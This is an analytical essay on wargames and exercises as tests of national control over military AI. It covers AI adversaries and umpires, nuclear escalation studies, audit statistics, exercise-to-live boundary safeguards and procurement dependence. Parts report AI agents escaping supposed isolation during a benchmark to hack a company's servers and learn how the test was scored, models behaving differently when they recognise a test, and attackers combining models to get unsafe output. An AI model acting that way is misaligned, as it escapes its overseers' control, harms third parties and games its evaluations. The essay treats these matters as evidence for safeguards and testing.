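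Careful approval is possible even with large numbers of targets. American forces struck about 340 targets a day in Iran. If an officer spent 20 minutes checking each one, the work would take about 113 hours a day, which is about 14 officers working eight-hour shifts. A large military can supply that many officers, but it may not want to, because saving staff is part of the appeal of AI. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000, and 14 reviewers would make up most of a team that size.

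The Air Force collected data on its operators' performance and workload in DASH 2, but its published results cover speed, quantity and quality, not how often operators rejected a bad recommendation. A later trial could measure this with little effort. The organisers could hide ten unsound plans among a hundred, some of them based on manipulated data, and count how many the officers rejected. They would also need to count how many sound plans the officers rejected, because an officer who rejected all hundred would catch every unsound one.

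## Using AI systems inside the exercise

An organiser who wants to hide ten unsound plans among a hundred needs somebody to write all hundred. Staff shortages limit most exercises, and 84 plays of the air-defence game would occupy umpires and a red team for a month. A language model is cheaper and can run at any hour. It can serve as a player, an umpire or the system under test. As the system under test, it advises the players as it would in a war, and the organisers watch what the players do with the advice. An organiser who confuses these roles may mistake the model's behaviour for a government's.

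### An AI plays Russia

In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University set 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries against an AI that played Russia. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the crisis, which began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, under naval escort. In each turn the NATO players had 30 minutes to decide by majority what the alliance would do. The AI was an off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT, already behind the best models of the time. Its prompt gave each Russian institution a weight and subtracted a penalty for escalation, calculated as the average of the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home.

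When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI responded with armed coast guard vessels, a protest to the UN Security Council, a ban on Arctic crude exports, staged footage of the boarding and deniable underwater operations. The response divided the attachés between those who wanted to press on and those who feared losing the public argument.

Specialists on Russia who reviewed the game found the AI too reasonable. It never made a nuclear threat or a wild gesture, and it escalated one measured step at a time. Wolfe attributes this partly to the models' training and partly to the prompt, which included a penalty that encouraged caution but nothing about Vladimir Putin's temperament or his fear of humiliation. The AI also made factual mistakes. It offered Poland better terms for liquefied gas that Russia does not sell there, and it based a "safety zone" on a convention that does not provide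 for one. The gamemaster was supposed to catch obvious errors, but the Latvian attaché was the one who spotted the false legal claim.

An AI opponent that applies steady, proportionate pressure would probably make a state's control over its military AI look better than it is. Officers facing such pressure have time to notice that a feed has stopped, or to find the person who can halt the software. They would have less time against a leader who switched suddenly from restraint to violence. The AI is also hard to compare with human role-players, because no human red team played the same crisis.

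Players may also treat an AI opponent differently from a human one. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), Americans playing China were willing to move more aggressively against an AI that stood in for the US National Security Council. Organisers can avoid this by not telling players whether their opponent is a human or an AI.

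### Where the escalation comes from

Other AI players have been far more violent. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play 21 nuclear crises against one another and against copies of themselves. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in every game except a 40-turn game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, and no model ever chose one.

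The rules of the game explain some of this. On Payne's scale, 450 marks the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 means all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. Each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so the scenarios may account for part of the difference. Players reached 1,000 three times. In two of those cases, the model had chosen a less violent action, but a rule that simulates accidents by occasionally making actions more violent raised it to 1,000. Payne describes the scenarios as deliberately artificial and wants researchers to calibrate such games against known patterns of human reasoning.

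Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the texts that models learn from. The classics of nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and few strategists have written about how to accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that escalation comes from the game instead. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute and let them write their own moves. When the players also set their own goals, they staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When the researchers then gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war and staged no demonstrations. The game turned nuclear only when the researchers told Red to settle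 the dispute on its own terms.

They ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways. It had no menu and, at first, no assigned goals. They do not know which difference mattered, so they propose a few hundred runs of one scenario on one fixed version of a model, varying the menu and the goals separately. The rival explanations may both be right, since an objective could trigger the escalation and the model could take its moves from the strategy books.

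| Game | What the designers gave the AI | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe | A penalty for escalation | Applied steady pressure and never made a nuclear threat |
| League and Dawson, first two versions | No assigned goal | Avoided war |
| League and Dawson, last version | An order to Red to settle the dispute on its terms | Used nuclear weapons |
| Payne | A menu, a contest to win and often a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of 21 games |

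These games used different models and scenarios, so the table cannot prove that the instructions caused the behaviour. It still gives a ministry good reason not to report an AI-played neighbour's escalation rate as a finding about the real neighbour.

### What cheap repetition is worth

Repeating a game reduces the effect of chance on the result, but not the effect of bias. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times while the butcher's thumb rests on the scale. Suppose a real neighbour would back down in 60% of crises like the one in the game, but the AI playing it backs down in 80%. Ten runs would typically give an estimate of 80%, with a margin of about 25 points either way, wide enough to include the true figure. A thousand runs would cut the margin to about 2.5 points, which would exclude the true figure and leave the ministry confident in a wrong estimate.

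Bias distorts comparisons less than it distorts absolute figures. If the same over-reasonable Red faces teams that have rehearsed a fallback and teams that have not, it is too gentle with both, and the gap between their results may still show whether rehearsal helps. That gap disappears if Red is so gentle that every team succeeds. The organisers could therefore write three versions of Red, one cautious, one with a fixed objective and one that reacts violently to humiliation, and test whether rehearsal helps against all of them.

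Panda and Reddie argue that games in which AI plays every side provide data about models and very little about how people would fight. League and Dawson answer that people and AI will probably make future decisions together, so researchers should study machine decisions too. As a test of national control, a game with an AI minister leaves out the person whose authority is in question. It could still serve as a trial run to find gaps in the rules before people play.

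An AI system used in a wargame must be able to follow the rules, even if the game is only a rehearsal. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports on Frontlines of Rasputitsa, the centre's first AI-enabled wargame, held on 28 November 2025. In one phase, AI played a complete game by itself and produced a coherent story, but with "critical procedural failures". NATO gives no figures, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the failures were. AI players may also repeat history instead of responding to the game. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever else had happened.

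The best check is to give people and models the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with three OpenAI models that are now obsolete. The game simulated a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, with 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the actions about as often as the experts did. For GPT-4 the number was ten and for GPT-4o it was nine, so the newer models were no closer to the experts in this respect. The discussions the models wrote for their imaginary teams had a "farcical harmony". Describing every team member as a strict pacifist, or every one as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change the teams' choices. Today's models may well do better, but a ministry should check before it uses one to play a timid or reckless leader.

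The experts' own choices bear more directly on control. They had to recommend rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, and Lamparth and colleagues told each team, at random, that the weapon's accuracy was high or low and that its crew was well or poorly trained. Neither factor detectably changed the teams' recommendations, though with only 48 teams the study could have missed a modest effect. But if officials do set the same rules regardless of a weapon's accuracy or its crew's training, their authority over it gives them less control than it seems to.

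### Checking an AI umpire

An AI umpire can rule in seconds and record its reasons every time. At first, the AI umpire in Rasputitsa explained the rules well but made mistakes applying them. It followed them much better once the designers put them into a structured format, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre. That fits Epstein's finding that AI judges rule more consistently when they start from a fixed rule.

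Neither experiment shows that the AI's rulings were right. Epstein had no human rulings to compare them with and proposes a blind audit of 40 rulings. The organisers would draw actions from the game's log and give human umpires the same briefing and die rolls the AI had, without showing them its decisions. They would then count how often the human and AI outcomes differ.

That count needs a correction, because an umpire who rules twice on the same action may not agree with himself. Let p be the chance that the AI rules an action a success, and q the chance that the human umpire does. They will disagree with this probability:

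p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Two rulings by the AI on the same action differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two by the human differ with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these, p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), from the probability that an AI ruling differs from a human one leaves (p − q)². This remainder is zero if the two umpires judge the action alike, and it grows as their judgments diverge.

Suppose the AI changes 14% of outcomes on a second run and a human umpire changes 10%. Even with no systematic difference between them, they would disagree on about 12% of outcomes. If they disagree on 25%, the other 13 points reflect a real difference. Human umpires therefore also need to judge the same cases twice, preferably some weeks apart. Because they have biases of their own, the audit can show where the AI differs from them but not which is right.

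Epstein made the same correction when replacing one company's AI judge with another's and estimated the real difference at only about three points, though there were too few games to be sure. The two judges may have been similarly sensible, or they may have made the same mistakes. Only human rulings could help show which.

A sample of 40 rulings can expose a very bad umpire, but it is too small to establish that an umpire is good. If six of the 40 differ, the true rate could be anywhere between about 7% and 29%. The auditors should therefore start with the rulings on which the conclusions depend. One finding in Epstein's test game rested on 190 of 378 rulings, and it held for almost every judge. Another rested on 15, and it changed for every judge that ruled a second time. In the air-defence game, a single ruling in each play determines whether the order to halt the movement software gets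 through, so a person should make that ruling, using the answers the engineers gave beforehand.

An AI judge's expressed uncertainty doesn't help in choosing which rulings to audit. Epstein let each member of a four-judge AI panel answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings. Wide disagreement within the panel also didn't predict which of its rulings would depart from the rulebook.

### Testing a system with its own double

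When a game uses a working AI instead of prewritten plans, observers can see what officers ask it and what they do when its answer changes from one question to the next. The drawback is that no two teams receive quite the same advice. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes unclassified games in which officers try out selected AI assistants.

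The assistant in the game may also differ from the one officers would use in a war. Rautenbach points out that the decision-support systems of most interest are classified or still to come, so organisers often have to use a stand-in. If the stand-in is a hosted model, its supplier may update it during a series of games. League and Dawson note that a local copy avoids this but may not be the version that leaders consult. The real system might also behave differently in a test than in a war. Organisers can therefore use a stand-in to show how officers handle such advice, but not to certify the system officers will be given.

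Snow Globe can automate several parts of a game, but using one model for all of them would be a mistake when the red team is trying to deceive the system under test. A model that treats a certain kind of report as reliable is unlikely to suggest forging one, so a red team built on the same model as the system may never try the deceptions the system is most vulnerable to.

A hypothetical example shows how misleading the result could be. Suppose there are 100 possible deceptions, and the defended system catches 80 of them. An unbiased red team tries 50, including ten of the 20 that work, and finds that the system catches 80%. A red team built on the same model as the system tries 47, including only two that work, because it does not generate the others. It reports that the system catches 45 of 47, or about 96%, and the ministry buys the system based on that figure.

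A double is, however, good at predicting how the defended system will respond. An enemy who knew which model a state relied on could practise on a copy, and the ministry can do the same, provided that the ideas for deceptions come from somewhere else. The umpires know what is really on the ferries, so they can recognise a wrong answer even if the model cannot.

Using another company's model for the red team should help only partly, because its developers probably trained it on many of the same strategic texts. Epstein's four AI judges came from four developers, but their requests went through one service, where a single fault could have affected them all. The umpire should also be a different model from the players, since research Epstein cites found that AI judges tend to favour their own text. People should still lead the red team and use several models as assistants.

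### When an exercise reaches live systems

On 9 November 1979, American air-defence aircraft took off in response to a false warning of attack. Somebody had mistakenly transmitted a recorded missile-attack scenario beyond the headquarters of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for such attacks. According to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, which draws on an American diplomatic account from the time, built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes. Commanders recalled the aircraft, none of which carried nuclear weapons, and no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert.

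AI could make such a mistake harder to spot. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical exercise in which one AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike, another turns the summary into a briefing, and a third finds the briefing and recommends an urgent response. Along the way, the label marking the strike as part of an exercise is lost. The duty officer then sees three reports that agree, but this should not make her more confident, because all three come from the same invented event. No breach of this kind was reported in two large exercises in October 2026, a US Army planning experiment with AI tools and NATO's Steadfast Duel.

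In July 2026 AI agents crossed the boundary that false information had crossed in 1979. OpenAI was testing them on a benchmark when they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (The game in Epstein's experiment is about this incident and what investigators could prove afterwards.) METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. It judged that their main aim was to learn how the test's scoring worked. AI players in a wargame might likewise try to learn how an AI umpire scores them.

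According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. This was a company's test and involved no armed force. But if a defence ministry's agents had done the same to a neighbouring country's network, the ministry could have spent a week honestly denying an attack that its own software had carried out.

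### Labels, permissions and trials of the boundary

Eurasia Review proposes three safeguards. The first is to label every fictional event and keep the label attached through each summary, export and exchange between allies. If a report's origin is unknown, the systems that receive it should not upgrade it to verified intelligence. In a no-notice exercise, a visible label would spoil the surprise, so the organisers could make it readable to the machines and safety officers but hide it from the players.

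Labels would not have helped at Hugging Face, where the problem was what the agents could reach. The second safeguard is a permission that covers only named effects, identifies the responsible authority and expires when the exercise ends. The receiving system has to enforce it, because writing "exercise only" in an agent's prompt does not block any action. Permissions also fail if an agent can bypass them, so the test network needs barriers that work without the agent's cooperation.

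The third safeguard is to test the boundary by trying to breach it. Before the main exercise, the directors remove the label from a report, replay an old briefing and send a simulated order towards a protected live service. They record what the systems blocked and what reached a person. They also check whether any task continued after the agent that started it had stopped, and how long it took to regain control. This trial would have exposed the problem with the island's patrol drones.

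Some organisers will object that so many controls make an exercise slow and artificial. Eurasia Review replies that the fictional enemy can be as difficult as anyone likes, so long as its effects stay inside the exercise. This works well for computer-based games, but in a live exercise real crews have to act on some of the orders. NATO's AI strategy calls for traceable and governable systems without prescribing a test of this boundary, and no trial of the proposal has been published. The boundary trial should still come first, because it would show whether the labels and permissions work.

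None of these measures covers a foreign government watching from outside. During NATO's Able Archer exercise in 1983, Soviet forces took unusual readiness measures, and a later American intelligence review concluded that some Soviet leaders may have feared a real attack. A ministry that moves missile batteries to test whether it can stop them will alarm its neighbour too. It can tell the neighbour the week and area in advance without spoiling the test for its own officers.

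## Which failures wargames can and cannot expose

A ministry choosing how to test for a failure has to ask what evidence would show that the failure exists. Moving real missile batteries to test a stop order is expensive and alarms the neighbouring country, so it is wasteful if five people could expose the same failure in an afternoon's wargame. Some failures can be found only by engineers, and a wargame is pointless for those.

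| Failure | What it takes to see it | How well a game exposes it | Method that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows who may approve an action or stop the system | The real office-holders, forced to decide | Well | The game itself |
| Departments have not agreed when an incident counts as an attack | Officials from each department, with the same ambiguous evidence | Well | The game itself |
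| There is no fallback, or it does not work | Staff who have to do the task without the system | Well if the fallback is missing, less well if it works badly | Live switch-off drill |
| A task depends on a supplier in a way nobody had mapped | Someone who traces the task from start to finish | Only where the scenario touches it | Contract audit, then a switch-off drill |
| Officers approve bad advice under time pressure | Working equipment at wartime speed | Weakly | Operational testing |
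| Leaders gamble or freeze when lives are at stake | Real stakes | Weakly | Study of past crises, a partial substitute |
| An enemy has a secret way to manipulate the system | Intelligence and technical access | Weakly | Classified red-teaming |
| The software has an unknown fault | Thousands of inputs, or an attacker searching for it | Not at all | Automated testing, technical red-teaming, monitoring in service |

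### People, authority and plans

Players in a wargame make real decisions about an imaginary battle. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, points out that when players in separate rooms pass orders and reports to one another, they are exercising real command and control. Analysts can therefore treat the records much like experimental data, though with less confidence if the game runs only once. If the minister's staff cannot find the supplier's telephone number during a game, this exposes a real gap in their knowledge, but only if the players hold the relevant jobs outside the game.

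Rubel describes a homeland security game in which a state emergency agency learned that federal help would not arrive after a disaster without a formal request. This finding did not depend on an accurate model of a hurricane. In another game, which brought the armed services together, players found that no service had invested enough in suppressing enemy air defences to support an early airborne assault. Rubel considered this finding solid enough to justify changing budgets. He doesn't name either game, so outsiders cannot check the details.

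Games expose missing thresholds in a similar way. Each department may have its own sensible rule for when an outage becomes an attack, and the rules conflict only when the departments have to give one answer. The cabinets in RAND's European exercises lost time to such conflicts.

A dependence that nobody has mapped is harder to find in a wargame, because players notice only what the scenario touches. The Pentagon discovered its dependence on Anthropic through real events. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) recounts the under secretary Emil Michael's version, given on a podcast. After the American raid that captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used its model. Anthropic has called the question routine, but Michael wondered what would happen if the software failed or refused a task in the next fight. He went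 to Hegseth, and the department's leaders realised that they had no alternative to Anthropic's software.

Michael was a party to the dispute and had an interest in presenting the company as a danger. But Claude was then the only model authorised for classified work, so the evidence that there was no alternative does not rest on his word. His question would have made a good inject, and an organiser could have put it to the same leaders months earlier.

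He had found the company's restrictions sooner, by reading the contracts. He told the online publication Pirate Wires that after taking over the department's AI work in August 2025, he found "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do", including planning strikes. The Reuters reporter Stone heard him describe dozens of restrictions in agreements covering the commands responsible for air operations over Iran, China and South America. A contract audit can find such limits without a wargame, and a wargame would reveal them only if the umpires had read the contract first.

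An audit has limits too. It needs engineers as well as lawyers, because what a supplier is allowed to do may differ from what it is able to do. Michael said that if an operator broke the terms, the model could theoretically "just stop in the middle of an operation", but the California court later found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy.

By May 2026 Michael was promising that the department would never again depend on one AI vendor, according to Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026). Having contracts with several vendors does not guarantee that a staff can switch between them in the middle of its work. The ministry in the air-defence game could test this in a live drill by turning off the model for one planning staff for 12 hours on a quiet day, while a second staff, with the model still running, stood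 ready to take over. Observers would record every task that stopped.

A drill can reveal dependences that no scenario writer thought of, because switching off the model affects everything connected to it. For example, staff at the fuel depot may turn out to have been using its forecasts for months. But the drill takes up a day's work, and 12 hours without the model would not show how staff would cope with a cut-off of three weeks, the length of the one under the June directive.

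### Speed, stakes and secrets

Most games distort time. In the air-defence game, six hours of crisis pass in half an hour, so the game can test who has authority but not whether an officer can judge a recommendation in 20 seconds.

The US Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000 produced a misleading lesson about speed of command. According to Rubel, the American side had to decide very quickly in the first exchanges to avoid catastrophic casualties. A small group of experts under the umpires' control played the national leadership, and the game's directors pressed them to decide quickly. They did, and the American side struck first and won overwhelmingly. The game was then taken to show that networked speed of command was very valuable. Rubel rejects that conclusion because the game's national leadership was so unrealistic.

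The US Air Force now makes a similar case for the speed of its AI planning tools. Organisers who give the cabinet's part to a few people and tell them to hurry leave out the political authority that a test of national control is supposed to examine.

Operational testing is better suited than wargames to questions of speed. Ordinary crews use the working system under wartime conditions, with the full flow of reports, while evaluators count how many bad recommendations the crews approve. The DASH experiments came close to this, but as far as published accounts show, they used no deliberately falsified data.

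Real stakes are even harder to reproduce. Rubel quotes Admiral Arleigh Burke as saying that "nobody can actually duplicate the strain that a commander is under", and found that players tend to be more aggressive than they would be with lives at risk. In Cold War games, American players often lost their amphibious groups by leaving them in exposed positions. They had no subordinate commanders to protest and no reason to save anything for after the game.

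Because a wargame has no real stakes, it could understate or overstate how willing players would be to halt a military AI system in a real crisis. A player may leave a doubtful targeting system running because nobody will die if it is wrong, or halt it readily because no real city will go undefended. Players may also behave differently when they know the game is about to end, which umpires can reduce by not telling them which turn is the last. For the effects umpires can't reduce this way, the best evidence of how people would really behave comes from past crises, though few involved anything like today's AI.

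Secrecy limits the umpires as well as the players. In an unclassified game, they have to guess how well an enemy could corrupt a feed. In a classified game, they can use intelligence estimates and the results of red-team programmes such as SABER, but these may be incomplete. Officials who learn from a game how to break their own state's system will restrict the report, so the official who manages the supplier's contract may not be cleared to read it.

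### What twenty successful plays establish

Suppose 20 teams play the turn in which the movement software has to be stopped, and every team stops it. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. The highest failure rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

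The ministry can therefore say only that the failure rate is probably below 14%, or about one crisis in seven. If teams failed in 3% of such crises, there would still be a 54% chance that none of the 20 did. The ministry would need 59 plays without a failure to lower the 14% limit to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

A single failure is more informative because it proves that the failure can happen, and the game's log will often show why. The 14% limit applies only to crises and players like those in the game, so results from twenty well-rested teams on a weekday afternoon provide little evidence about how a tired team would perform at four in the morning.

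### Faults that nobody knows about

A fault that the umpires write into a scenario shows how people deal with it, but it cannot show whether the real system contains one. Connecting the real system to the game would help less than one might expect. Suppose the system has a fault that one input in 10,000 triggers, and the game feeds it 200 inputs. The chance that the fault appears at all is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02

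If one input in 10,000 triggers a fault, a wargame with 200 inputs has a 2% chance of triggering it, and somebody would still have to notice it. Repeating the game would add little if every play used the same 200 inputs, as a fair comparison between teams requires. In a war, the system might receive 5,000 reports a day, and the chance of triggering the fault would be 39% on the first day and 97% within a week.

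Engineers would need about 30,000 varied inputs for a 95% chance of triggering the fault, which automated tests can supply far more easily than 150 games could. They would also need a way to recognise wrong answers, but open-ended advice may have no agreed right answer. An enemy who had found the trigger would send it deliberately, so technical red teams have to search for triggers as an enemy would, rather than rely on ordinary testing to hit them by chance. Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so a model that passes may still fail in a war.

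### How much confidence testing justifies

Richard and colleagues asked in August 2026 how much confidence current testing methods can justify for AI agents in command and control. They break the case for trusting a system into a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two. For the island state's patrol agent, the claim might be that it will not provoke foreign ships, and the evidence a month of trials in which it never did. The argument would have to be a reason to expect the agent now watching the strait to behave like the one in the trials.

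This argument is the weakest part in the case of agents. Since the trials, the island's agent may have started consulting new sources or passed its own guesses from one watch to the next as observations. Even then, current practice does not require a new test if nobody has changed the software.

Richard and colleagues conclude that the published methods do not support broad claims about how a whole system will behave. If the methods mature, testers might be able to support narrower claims, such as that an agent is suitable for one role under stated conditions, that its results vary within a known range when it repeats a task, or that evaluators can recognise an unsafe plan even when the final answer looks acceptable.

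Another narrow claim would help the island most, namely that separate software checks high-consequence actions against written rules before they take effect. A rule requiring an officer's approval before more than two drones approach a foreign ship would have stopped the six that blocked the survey vessel, whatever the agent had concluded about the vessel. But the navy would have to write the rule before it knew which mistake the agent would make.

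Even if every component has been tested and certified separately, a ministry cannot infer that the assembled system is safe. In an experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, attackers who combined two models obtained unsafe output 43% of the time, compared with less than 3% when they attacked either model alone. The attackers chose the combination themselves, so 43% is not an estimate for a military system.

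Some evidence can come only from the system in use. One method is to keep a frozen copy of the approved system, run a sample of live inputs through it, and compare its behaviour with that of the system in service. If the two diverge too far, officials would have to approve the system again, although nobody yet knows how much divergence is too much. For doubts that no test can settle, Richard and colleagues recommend an expiry date and a named owner, which seems wise.

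These conclusions need some caution because they are based mainly on public American, British and NATO documents, and secret programmes may do better. The weaknesses were also inferred from how agents and test methods work, not from field tests of an agent, and many of the remedies are unproven in command and control.

A high approval rate doesn't show how well officers are supervising a system, because they approve more recommendations both when the system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes a habit. Richard and colleagues want militaries to record rejections and the reasons for them. Game designers would help to distinguish reliability from habit by hiding unsound plans among the recommendations, as suggested for the DASH trials.

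These methods work better in combination. In *The Use of M&S and Wargaming to Address Wicked Problems*, Pournelle recommends a repeated cycle of wargames, operations analysis (the mathematical study of military operations) and exercises, because each can strengthen the others. For the ministry, the umpires could learn from a contract audit what the supplier may do, and get odds from a technical red team. The game would then show which fallback the players choose, and a switch-off drill would show how long it takes. If the drill takes 20 hours and the umpires' book allows nine, they can correct the book before the next game.

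### An exercise and the event that followed

Nine months before the June directive, RUSI's organisers warned their players that the neutral Federation might block cloud services for specific functions, such as long-range targeting. The directive led to a much wider cut-off, which affected AI models.

The wargame did anticipate that the supplier's own government could cause the trouble, and its players wished they had negotiated terms before the crisis. In June there was no time to negotiate. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday in Washington (10:21 p.m. in London). The company announced the same day that it was disabling the models.

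Several of RUSI's groups also wanted to extend planning to civilian parts of government, although the exercise was about defence. In June, the British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies doing vital research had lost access, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

The exercise missed at least as much as it exposed. The Federation was a neutral power whose customers were at war, but in June an ally imposed the restriction on friendly countries in peacetime. A European Commission spokesman responded that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". RUSI's players feared a block that would depend on how they used the service. The directive depended on the user's nationality, so a state could have lost access to the models even if it had promised never to plan a strike with them.

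RUSI's remedies also suited a different kind of loss. The allies could copy their data to Country Four's servers, but a customer cannot copy a model that the supplier keeps on its own machines. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so the easiest fallback in June was probably an older model from the same company. That would not have helped if the government had cut off the whole company.

The match is also weak evidence of the exercise's value because the organisers supplied the warning, so whoever wrote the scenario deserves most of the credit for anticipating the events of June. The players did not discover the danger through play and never had to cope with it.

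A single match would prove little even if the players had thought of it themselves. Suppose governments and think tanks hold 30 exercises in a year, each with five warnings, and each warning has a 2% chance of coming true the following year. On average, three of the 150 warnings would come true, and the chance of at least one doing so would be 95%. People would remember only the exercises with a match. RUSI's scenario also included an invasion and a missile campaign, and nobody counts these as failed predictions.

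A fairer check would include games that never became famous. Curry (2020), in *Professional wargaming*, describes a retrospective study of a sample of declassified professional games, from the British War Office's rules of 1896 to recent games about Ukraine. The study found significant errors, which Curry treats as a reason to doubt confident claims about what games can predict.

Agreement between games can mislead too. Rubel describes a large military organisation that gave a finding more weight the more games it appeared in. But the same senior experts attended one game after another and tended to make the same comments each time, so findings recurred partly because the same people were there. The European exercises on AI and cloud services could have this problem if they draw on the same small group of officials and companies.

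The June cut-off shows that RUSI's scenario was plausible. To judge wargaming as a method, researchers would have to compare organisations that had rehearsed such a loss with similar ones that had not, and see which coped better in June. No such comparison appears to be public.

### When a pass makes matters worse

Critics can object that exercises do harm because a ministry that passes one will relax. Wargamers have acknowledged this danger. In *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (2017), a working group distinguished a valid game, which people play as designed and report honestly, from a useful one, which leads people to act in ways that affect national security, and noted that utility "can be negative". For example, the ministry might run 20 successful plays and then scrap the older, domestically made program that its fallback relies on. Even with a true failure rate of 10%, all 20 plays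 would succeed about one time in eight.

False confidence usually exists before anyone plays a wargame. The Admiralty trusted its plan for shipping the army to France until Grierson's game, and by Michael's account the Pentagon's leaders had overlooked their dependence on one AI model. Cancelling exercises would leave such confidence in place.

The critics are right that a pass gives officials a document to cite. An official who only believes that the fallback works may listen to doubts, but one with a favourable report can use it to dismiss them. The report should therefore make overclaiming difficult, for example by stating the model's version, the kind of crisis, the number of plays and the highest failure rate consistent with the result. It should also expire when the supplier updates the model or when most of the staff who played have left their posts.

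Organisers can also make the game progressively harder until teams begin to fail. If every team restores its air-defence plan within 12 hours, the organisers can remove a second data feed, then the printed list of priorities, then the most experienced planner. A report that teams coped until they lost the second feed is less likely to be mistaken for a guarantee, and it shows the ministry what to protect next. If the sponsor refuses to fund plays that are likely to end in failure, the auditors should ask what it wanted from the exercise.
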